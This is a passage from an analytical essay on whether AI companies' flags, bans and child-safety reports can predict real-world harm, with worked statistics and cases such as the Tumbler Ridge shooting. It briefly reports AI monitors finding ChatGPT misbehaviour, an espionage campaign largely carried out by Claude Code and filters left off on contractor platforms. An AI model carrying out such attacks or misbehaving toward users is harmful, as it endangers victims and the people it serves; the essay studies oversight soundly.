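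OpenAI publishes less about its classifiers' errors. The accuracy section of its EU report for 2024 gives no error rate. OpenAI reports there that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test combining precision and sensitivity, but a relative improvement can't be used in the flag equation. Better figures may come, because the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest obligations of the EU's Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Act's reporting templates include fields for the accuracy, precision and sensitivity (recall) of these services' automatic moderation.

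### What bans and child-safety reports record

A ban usually follows more scrutiny than a flag, so bans may be a more reliable sign of abuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans.

Neither percentage is the error rate, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal, and operators of fake accounts have little reason to. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since people who believe they are innocent are more likely to appeal.

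A ban can be correct without involving abuse. Anthropic can close accounts for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on supported regions. The total number of bans does not distinguish between using Claude from an unsupported country and using it to write phishing emails. To nowcast fraud, an analyst would need the number of bans for fraud alone.

Child-safety reports are far more specific. US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 84% of them came from hash matching. A match with a known image is rarely a mistake, so precision should be very high.

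But most of these reports concern images that already existed before anyone uploaded them to Claude. The crime is real, but the chatbot may not have contributed to it. A signal can therefore have almost no false flags and still measure something other than harm that AI causes. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that detects images not in the databases, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child.

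OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, but the number of offenders could be much lower. In its account of the first half of 2025, OpenAI explained that it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress. These estimates look closer to the data needed to nowcast suicides.

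| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The categories overlap because one person may show several signs. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

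OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had clinicians check the guides, and used them to estimate how common the conversations were in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. It also warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI added in a footnote that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

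If 0.15% is an uncorrected flag rate, the flag equation shows that quite different true shares could have produced it. A true share of 0.10% would do so with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.06%, as would a true share of 0.25% with a sensitivity of 60% and no false positives. OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell which share is closer to the truth.

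Even a perfect measurement would show distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic episodes whether or not they use a chatbot, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many of them. Talking to ChatGPT may have made some of them worse, helped others and made no difference to the rest. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT, or at least have evidence about how it answered.

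OpenAI's post estimates that an update to its model cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If bad responses contribute to deaths, the same number of distressed users should now lead to fewer deaths, so the conversion ratio would have fallen without any change in the signal. OpenAI did not publish the rate before the update, so an outsider cannot calculate how many distressed users received a bad response.

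That number would come closer to measuring harm, but it would depend more on judgement. Clinicians who rated whether the model's responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates, and it cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with these. A single estimate cannot show a trend, so it cannot serve as a leading indicator. Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to release. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety-related research at OpenAI, warning that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them.

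Other internal information may be more closely related to harm from the system itself. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI models that review millions of conversations for misbehaviour by ChatGPT and record the apparent effect on the user. They found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. A weekly count of the misbehaviour they find would measure the model's conduct instead of the user's state of mind, though it would also include false positives.

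Users' complaints can also contain early information. OpenAI's executives were receiving emails about strange, revelatory conversations in March 2025, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. That was seven months before the company published its estimates of psychosis and mania. The emails described what the conversations were like, which a flag on a single message does not, but nobody could have calculated from them how common such conversations were.

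### Usage counts as a measure of exposure

Counts of users and messages avoid most of these problems because they have no threshold, queue or false positives, and a company can have them within a day. However, they provide only *E* in the flag equation.

Even measuring exposure takes more than one number. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. If the number of users stays the same but each sends twice as many messages, there are more opportunities for harm, which a count of users won't show.

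The mix of requests changes as well. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice had become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while help with coding had fallen to 4.6%. A request for advice probably leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to polish an email, and coding matters more for cybercrime. The best measure of exposure for a nowcast of one type of harm would therefore be the number of conversations on the relevant subject. However, the company needs a classifier to count these conversations, which reintroduces classification errors.

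Usage counts can still be used to correct the other signals for growth. Dividing flags by users gives *π* · *s* + (1 − *π*) · *f*, which does not rise merely because the service gains users. In the illustration, however, nearly all the flags would still be false. For harms that rare, a company would need to count confirmed cases and the flags its staff had reviewed, as well as total flags.

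## Whether flagged activity comes before recorded harm

An accurate flag helps a nowcast only if it appears before the harm is recorded. In the best-documented case so far, a flag came about eight months before an attack. But that case involves one person, so it doesn't show whether more flags are followed by more harm, as a nowcast would require.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The victims were the attacker's mother and brother, along with five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The attacker also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), and then died by suicide.

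O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described how the company handled the attacker's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automatic system had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The ban came between 225 and 254 days before the attack, depending on the day in June.

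After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed, and told the police about it. It is unclear whether any system had flagged that account. Mark Follman, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, had asked OpenAI this and was still waiting for an answer in late September, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

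OpenAI has also changed its criteria for referring cases to the police. Staff can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The same conversations would therefore count as a police referral in 2026 but not in 2025.

Much of the other public information comes from lawsuits, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the company twice refused, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies such concerns influenced the decision. Vennavally-Rao cites an earlier *Wall Street Journal*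 report that some safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

On 3 December, a US judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The families' complaints quote a conversation from spring 2025 in which the attacker wrote about considering a mass-casualty attack. They also describe talk of attacking a shopping mall in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary (Johnson, *‘Barbie with a body count’* (2026)). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 10,000 messages that mention neither the school nor any plaintiff.

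### How long before the attack, and before the record

The ban came before both the attack and any public record of ChatGPT's connection to it. News of the banned account appeared within 11 days of the attack, so the reporting delay was short by this measure.

Court records took longer to appear. Victims' families had filed seven lawsuits before witnesses, including school staff and students, filed another 30 in early September (Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The government of British Columbia sued later that month, alleging that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). An analyst who counted each lawsuit as a separate harm would have recorded this one attack as at least 38 harms, 31 of them about seven months late.

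A nowcast also needs a fairly steady interval between signal and harm, which a single case cannot establish. Even here, the interval depends on which activity the analyst counts. The attack came about eight months after the ban. But according to the complaint, the last exchange with ChatGPT was on the day of the attack, so a flag on the second account could have come at any time up to that day.

The attacker's use of ChatGPT also fell before the attack. OpenAI says it dropped by more than 90% after the attacker wrote about switching to other AI tools, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). A weekly count of this user's worrying messages would probably have fallen in the months when the danger was growing.

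Flags predict harm less well when the time between the two varies, even if every flag is correct. If flags double for one month and the corresponding harms are spread evenly over the next 12 months, each of those months has only about 8% more harm than usual. In Sweden, by contrast, a rise in ICU admissions mainly helped predict deaths about two weeks later.

### Predicting one attack and predicting the number of attacks

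A flag can come before a particular attack without the number of flags predicting the number of attacks, and the reverse is also possible.

The Swedish statisticians didn't need to know which ICU patients would die, and insurers can estimate next year's car accidents without knowing who will crash. Police who want to prevent an attack need a name and, if possible, a place and a date. The attacker had allegedly discussed a mall and a high-rise, not the school. That difference matters a great deal to police, but not to someone who only wants to estimate how many attacks there will be.

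Such an estimate requires knowing what happened after all the other flags, which the police don't need to know. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| | Recorded attack followed | No recorded attack followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Account flagged for violence** | Tumbler Ridge and any similar cases | Number unknown to the public |
| **Account not flagged** | Number unknown | Nearly all users |

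News reports about Tumbler Ridge began with the attack and worked backwards to the flag. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. Journalists have no reason to write about an account that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 and whose owner then harmed no one. People who read only about flags that came before attacks could easily conclude that such flags are strong warnings, even if 99,999 out of every 100,000 were not followed by an attack.

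O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI flagged for violence in the same period, including those followed by no attack. Without that number, we can't calculate how often an attack follows a flag. If one user later carried out an attack, the rate would be one in 1,000 if OpenAI had banned 1,000 such accounts, but one in 100,000 if it had banned 100,000. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for January to June 2025, but not the reasons for the bans or what the users did next. Because planned attacks are rare among users, most of these accounts probably belong in the upper right cell of the table.

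Even with a complete count of bans, researchers would have to find out what the banned users did afterwards to tell whether bans come before recorded harm. They could perhaps compare users' names with police records, but many accounts do not use a real name.

Harms that no flag preceded, counted in the lower left cell, also matter because they make a signal less useful. The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 may be an example. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and the company replies that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That legal defence does not establish whether an automatic system had flagged anything.

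A nowcast could be useful even if few flags led to attacks. If one in every 50,000 flagged accounts consistently led to a recorded attack, an analyst could accurately calculate the expected number of attacks from the number of flagged accounts. But the analyst must first show that flags and attacks are related in this way, and for rare harms that takes too long.

Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a month and two recorded attacks follow, on average. If flags rise by 20% and attacks rise in proportion, the average becomes 2.4. Monthly counts of this size vary by about 1.5 through chance alone, so an analyst would need roughly nine years of data before the rise and nine years after it to distinguish the two averages with reasonable confidence. With 2,000 frauds a month instead of two attacks, one month on each side would be enough, provided the frauds were independent of one another.

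The signal also depends on whether a company counts refused messages or accounts. By OpenAI's figures, this one person received more than 1,800 refusals, which could noticeably raise a count of refused messages. A count of accounts would rise by one, or by two if the company also caught the second account.

### What threat reports show about timing

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe groups they have caught misusing their models. These reports provide more cases than the news does, including some with no known harm. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they usually leave out the date they first noticed the activity.

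OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers fraud and covert propaganda. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two propaganda campaigns. The table also includes an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025.

| Case | What the developer saw | What others knew or had suffered | Which came first |
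|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men | A scam already in operation | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Harm came before the ban; date of the first complaint unknown |
| Fake law firms offering to recover money lost to scams | Accounts that wrote to victims; no date for the ban | FBI alert, apparently from 13 August 2025 | FBI alert came before OpenAI's report; order of detection unknown |
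| Pro-Russian articles about African politics | An account it investigated after a lead from Meta | Meta already knew about the operation | Meta's discovery |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | A request for help with planning, which ChatGPT refused | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT | The request |
| Two campaigns about US technology policy | Accounts that produced posts and images | X apparently suspended some linked accounts on its own | Order of detection unknown; little sign of harm |
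| Espionage using Claude Code | An attack that Claude largely carried out | Attackers broke into government and infrastructure networks | Break-ins came before the disruption; when victims knew is unclear |

The date of the FBI alert is inferred from its number, 250813. OpenAI may have banned the accounts before or after that date. The case shows only that an official warning existed about six months before OpenAI's report, so anyone who waited for the report would have had no advance notice over that warning.

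The request for help against Japan's prime minister is the only case in the table where the developer's system clearly received a sign of the plan before the campaign began. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on the campaign, which is how OpenAI learned that it had apparently gone ahead. It is unclear whether any staff noticed the refused request at the time, and a count of filter triggers might not have included it.

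The ban on the fake dating agency came after the harm had begun, but the first flag may still have come before many of the victims' complaints. The companies could show which came first by publishing the date of the first flag alongside the date of the ban.

OpenAI's February report also includes a case with no known harm. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write emails offering paid consulting work to US officials and analysts. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied. Any estimate of how often flagged activity comes before recorded harm should count cases like this, but a company's selection of notable examples cannot show how common they are.

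*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automatic safeguards found some of the accounts, and company investigators found others. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the users did, so the sample probably leaves out accounts that were banned quickly and left little evidence.

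The users' requests give some indication of whether a flag would come before harm. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to write malicious software, which usually happens before an attack, so a flag could come well before any harm. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network after breaking into it.

Flagged activity appears to be shifting towards later stages of an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that between the first and second halves of the year, searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%. If this continues, the typical flag will come closer to the harm, or after it, and an estimate of the interval between flag and harm based on the 2025 data would be too long.

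Guru and colleagues also found that the share of users who posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk score includes ratings from Anthropic's own classifiers and the potential consequences of an attack, so it cannot replace a count of actual harms.

Even the public record of these cases came from the developer. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 3 June 2026, is based on an analysis Anthropic published that day. This single entry covers a year of bans and appeared two to 15 months after they were imposed. An analyst who tested Anthropic's bans against such entries would partly be comparing the company's data with the company's own publications. The bans would always come first simply because Anthropic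 cannot report a ban before imposing it.

### Do minor events predict severe ones?

Severe harms are too rare for a statistical model, so an analyst might hope to estimate them from minor events, which are much more common. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion.

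Later evidence from industry does not support a constant ratio, which a company would need in order to estimate AI disasters from its count of blocked requests. In 1969, Frank Bird used reports from 297 companies and found ten minor injuries for each serious one. His ratio is hard to compare with Heinrich's because their categories differed, and the ratio depends on where one draws the line between minor and serious.

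After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A worker slipping on a wet floor and a tower overfilling with fuel have different causes, so fewer slips do not make an explosion less likely.

For example, suppose a factory has 10,000 cuts a year, of which one in 10,000 is fatal, and 1,000 falls from a height, of which one in 100 is fatal. It can expect 11 deaths a year, one from cuts and 10 from falls. If better gloves halve the number of cuts, total injuries drop by 45%, but expected deaths drop only to 10.5, or by about 5%.

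Minor events can be informative when they share a cause with severe ones. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. This supports comparing minor and severe events of the same kind, such as near-falls and fatal falls, but it does not provide a single ratio of minor to severe events for all accidents.

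Evidence from AI companies also suggests that severity does not simply follow volume. Guru and colleagues write that the highest-risk users are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". The group behind the espionage campaign received Anthropic's maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 of the techniques that security experts list for cyberattacks, compared with a median of 16 in the sample. But several low-risk users used more than 30, and across all accounts the correlation between the range of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. The espionage group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction.

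Propaganda varies just as much. OpenAI describes a single batch of posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to how popular the publishing accounts were, which a count of flags inside ChatGPT would not measure.

### Which harms have a short and common path from flag to record

Online fraud comes closest to what a nowcast needs. Scammers write messages with an AI model's help, victims pay, and some complain to the police, a bank or a consumer agency. This sequence can take weeks instead of years, and it happens often enough to give analysts large monthly counts.

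Those counts contain less information than their size suggests, because a single operation can have hundreds of victims. If 20 operations defraud 300 people each, there are 6,000 victims. Treating the victims as independent gives a random error of about 1%, but if the number of operations is what varies by chance, the error is about 22%. The analyst would also do better to predict all complaints about a particular type of fraud than only those that mention AI, since few victims can tell whether a model wrote the messages, although fraud committed without AI would then also affect the count.

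For images of child sexual abuse, the path is even shorter, but it is circular, because a company's flags largely predict its own reports.

Cyberattacks are less suitable. Someone who asks for malicious software may use it the next day, a year later or never, and the victim may take months to notice the break-in or may keep it secret. A count limited to one frequent type, such as ransomware, might work if companies had to report every case. Espionage is rarer, and its victims have strong reasons not to report it.

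Worrying conversations about suicide are common. Official statistics record suicides reliably, but they do not normally record whether the person had confided in a chatbot, and lawsuits and newspapers connect only a few deaths with chatbots. A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for a day or for a year, so the interval between worrying conversations and a recorded death is not known.

Mass violence is the harm least suited to prediction from the number of flags, because attacks are too rare and the time between a flag and an attack varies too much. But the Tumbler Ridge attack shows that a flag can come early enough for somebody to act on it, which is a reason for companies to investigate such flags carefully.

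## When the signal changes and the harm does not

Flags can appear well before harm is recorded and still mislead an analyst if the number of harms per flag keeps changing. In Sweden, the ratio of deaths to ICU admissions probably changed because of vaccination, which the hospitals did not control. An AI company can itself change the number of harms per flag by rewriting a rule or adjusting a classifier, much as Google's changes to its search service may have distorted its flu estimates. Some counts that AI companies publish have grown at least eightfold within a year, and in the one case where outsiders learned the main reason, it was unrelated to people misusing AI.

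### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of banned accounts, appeals and reversed bans for each half-year. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversed bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
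| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

If the conversion ratio had been stable, recorded harm would have fallen by 37%, then doubled, then risen almost eightfold. Anthropic published no explanation for the latest rise in bans with the figures. Possible causes include more misuse, which would increase harm, and more people using Claude, which might. Wider grounds for a ban, better detection and automated sign-ups could also have contributed, and these could raise the number of bans while harm stayed the same.

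In February and August 2025, Anthropic cited only violations of its usage policy as grounds for banning users. By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions, which excludes China. Anthropic may have been banning users on these grounds before it listed them. The wording did not change between January and July 2026, so the new wording alone cannot explain the eightfold rise.

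Stricter enforcement of the same rules could explain more of the change. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic says it uses evolving detection systems to find and ban accounts that break its regional policy. But the company doesn't publish how many bans it makes for each reason.

With automated sign-ups, one person or organisation can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to train their own models on Claude's answers. Campaigns like this can explain only a small part of the rise, since it would take more than 400 networks of that size to produce the additional 10 million bans. Ordinary spammers may have opened many more accounts.

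The same user can also be banned repeatedly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that some users could return through replacement accounts. If the company catches everyone who returns, 1,000 offenders produce 2,000 bans when half of them return after each ban, and 10,000 when 90% do.

Operators of fake accounts seldom have reason to appeal, so if such accounts had made up almost the whole rise, appeals per 100 bans should have fallen, but they barely changed. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. That could be because a lower threshold caught more innocent users or because the staff who handle appeals became more lenient. Some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year, which would make both comparisons less reliable.

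The figures for the second half of 2026 will be hard to compare with any of these. In August and September, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations. A new usage policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns from the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into a single section. If Anthropic counted bans by section, bans for fraud could fall in November even if fraudsters carried on as before. The update also addresses abusive behaviour towards the models, so some future bans may be unrelated to harm to people.

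Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to act when it suspects a violation, whereas the company's transparency page describes what it may do when it learns of one. The company may suspend an account, close it, or throttle it, restricting how much the user can do. If staff began to throttle accounts they would previously have closed, the number of bans would fall.

A company can also change which conversations its classifiers check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on these platforms. None of those exchanges could trigger the filters, whatever the users asked. Once a company extends its classifiers to such traffic, the number of triggers can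 rise even if what people write does not change.

### A million reports from Amazon

The form US companies use to send child-safety reports to NCMEC has a "Generative AI" box. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Many people took this as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the misunderstanding to a *New York Times* article from July 2025. The newspaper cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a US Senate bill later used the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate.

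NCMEC published its own figures in September 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* described the rise from 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025 as reflecting growing misuse. Even the total was uncertain, because Amazon's 380,000 reports and OpenAI's 75,027 for the same period add up to more than 440,419. NCMEC and the newspaper probably counted differently.

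Amazon's explanation became public on 29 January 2026 in a Bloomberg article, which The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had checked data collected to train AI models, including data from the public web, against known images of real victims. It said it removed the material before training and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

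Many of the reports may not have concerned abuse images. Amazon said it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. Hash matching is very precise when a company requires a close match, but a company that accepts looser matches can report far more files, so even this seemingly objective count depends on the threshold.

The misunderstanding lasted six months partly because of the form. In NCMEC's technical instructions, the mark means that a file is believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn explains that companies also used it for known images in training data, text requests for abuse images, and attempts to upload known images with a prompt. NCMEC had known about these uses since at least early 2025. Companies could explain what they meant in a text box, but Amazon's reports contained very little information. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn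 that it had learned of the false positives only in the week before the article.

*The Work Never Stops*, which NCMEC published on 31 March 2026, breaks down the 2025 reports. All the figures in the table except those in the first row are minimums, so the rows do not add up to 1.5 million.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
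| Users altering or otherwise using abuse images with AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| A link to AI that the report did not explain | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse images in training data, from other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

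Only about 0.5% of the 1.5 million reports clearly concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images. Adding attempts and alterations raises the share to about 12%.

The harm probably did increase, though far less than the total did. Excluding Amazon's, there were between 330,000 and 400,000 reports in 2025, about five or six times the total for 2024. That comparison may understate the growth, because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those carried the AI mark, reports from everyone else grew ninefold to elevenfold. Some of that growth could again reflect changes in how companies search and report.

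The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts AI-generated videos separately. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that its analysts found 3,440 photo-realistic AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,362%, which implies about 13 the year before. The increase does not depend on whether a company ticked a box, but the count can also rise because analysts search more or in different places.

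Companies marked a million reports that contained no AI-generated images, and they also failed to mark most of the files that were AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

An analyst who predicted harm from the number of marked reports, using a conversion ratio from the first half of 2024, would have overestimated the harm by a large factor a year later. The correction came only after six months, and an early signal is much less useful if analysts wait that long to learn what it measured. In its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC notes significant improvements in Amazon's reporting in early 2026, so the series may now have another break.

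A change in the law can have a similar effect. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking. Online platforms submitted 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new number more realistic. The new count is probably more accurate, but anyone who compared the two years directly would conclude that trafficking had grown more than twelvefold.

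### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC increased 79-fold in one year. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the 2025 and 2026 figures come from OpenAI.

| First half of | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

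The number of pieces of content reported rose only 23-fold between 2024 and 2025. An average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and one in 2025. OpenAI may have begun to file a separate report for each piece, or the cases may have changed. Either way, the growth factor is more than three times as large when counting reports instead of pieces of content.

In a longer version of the same article, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila attributed the increase to greater capacity to review reports, more features that accepted image uploads and the growing popularity of the company's products. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had announced in August 2025 that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. If users grew by about the same factor between the two half-years, reported pieces per user rose almost sixfold.

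The other two reasons have different implications for a nowcast. A new upload feature gives users another way to misuse the product, so the growth in reports may partly reflect a real increase in misuse. But hiring more reviewers raises the count even if users' behavior does not change. OpenAI did not say how much each reason contributed, and it gives no explanation with its 2026 figures, which were 69% higher than a year before.

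Anthropic also changed its unit of counting. It reported 421 pieces of content for the second half of 2024, 613 for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half. For the first half of 2026, it gave the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. If each earlier report covered one piece of content, the number of reports tripled between the last two periods. If each covered an average of 3.4 pieces, as OpenAI's did in early 2024, the number rose tenfold. Anthropic's description of its methods also changed between August 2025 and January 2026, from hash matching alone to hash matching and classifiers, around the time the content count rose eightfold from 613 to 5,005.

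### What a lower threshold does to a regression

A regression estimates how one quantity has moved with another in past data. To see how a threshold affects it, suppose that *N* of a chatbot's *E* users are fraudsters and that each leads to *h* recorded frauds a month on average. With sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, as before:

flags = *s* · *N* + *f* · (*E* − *N*)

recorded frauds = *h* · *N*

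Solving the first equation for *N* and inserting the result in the second gives:

recorded frauds = [*h* / (*s* − *f*)] · (flags − *f* · *E*)

The slope, or coefficient on flags, is *h* / (*s* − *f*). The equation first subtracts *f* · *E*, which is roughly the number of false flags. A lower threshold raises both *s* and *f*, so it changes the slope and the constant even if *N* and *h* stay the same.

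The next table uses invented numbers: a million users, 1,000 fraudsters and 0.07 recorded frauds per fraudster a month.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudsters flagged (*s*) | 60% | 90% |
| Share of other users flagged (*f*) | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| True flags a month | 600 | 900 |
| False flags a month | 100 | 999 |
| Recorded frauds a month | 70 | 70 |
| Slope (more frauds per additional flag) | 0.117 | 0.078 |
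| Constant | −12 | −78 |

When the company loosens the threshold, flags rise from 700 to 1,899. An analyst who still uses the old equation estimates 0.117 × 1,899 − 12, or about 210 frauds, three times the true number.

Refitting the regression to all the data can create the opposite error. Suppose half the months have 900 fraudsters and the other half 1,100, so recorded frauds vary between 63 and 77. If the analyst combines equal numbers of months from before and after the change, the slope falls to about 0.0014, less than 2% of its correct value under either threshold. Most of the variation in flags now comes from the company's decision, which had no effect on fraud. The regression therefore estimates about 70 frauds almost regardless of the number of flags, and the analyst may discard a signal that worked well under both thresholds.

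Using logarithms, as the Swedish models do for deaths, would not fully solve this. If a change multiplied all flags by the same factor, a regression on the logarithm of flags would keep its slope and need only a new constant. Here the true flags rise by half and the false ones tenfold, so the slope and the constant both have to change.

### Dividing, freezing and marking

Dividing flags by users, conversations or another measure of exposure removes the effect of growth in use. For OpenAI's reports, it would remove roughly a factor of four from the increase between 2024 and 2025. It would not help in the fraud example, where the number of users never changes. The denominator also has to cover the same activity as the signal. If Anthropic's usage counts included the 133 million exchanges that its classifiers did not check, the flag rate would be too low. For bans, new accounts may be a better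 denominator than active users, because a company can close a fake account before anyone uses it.

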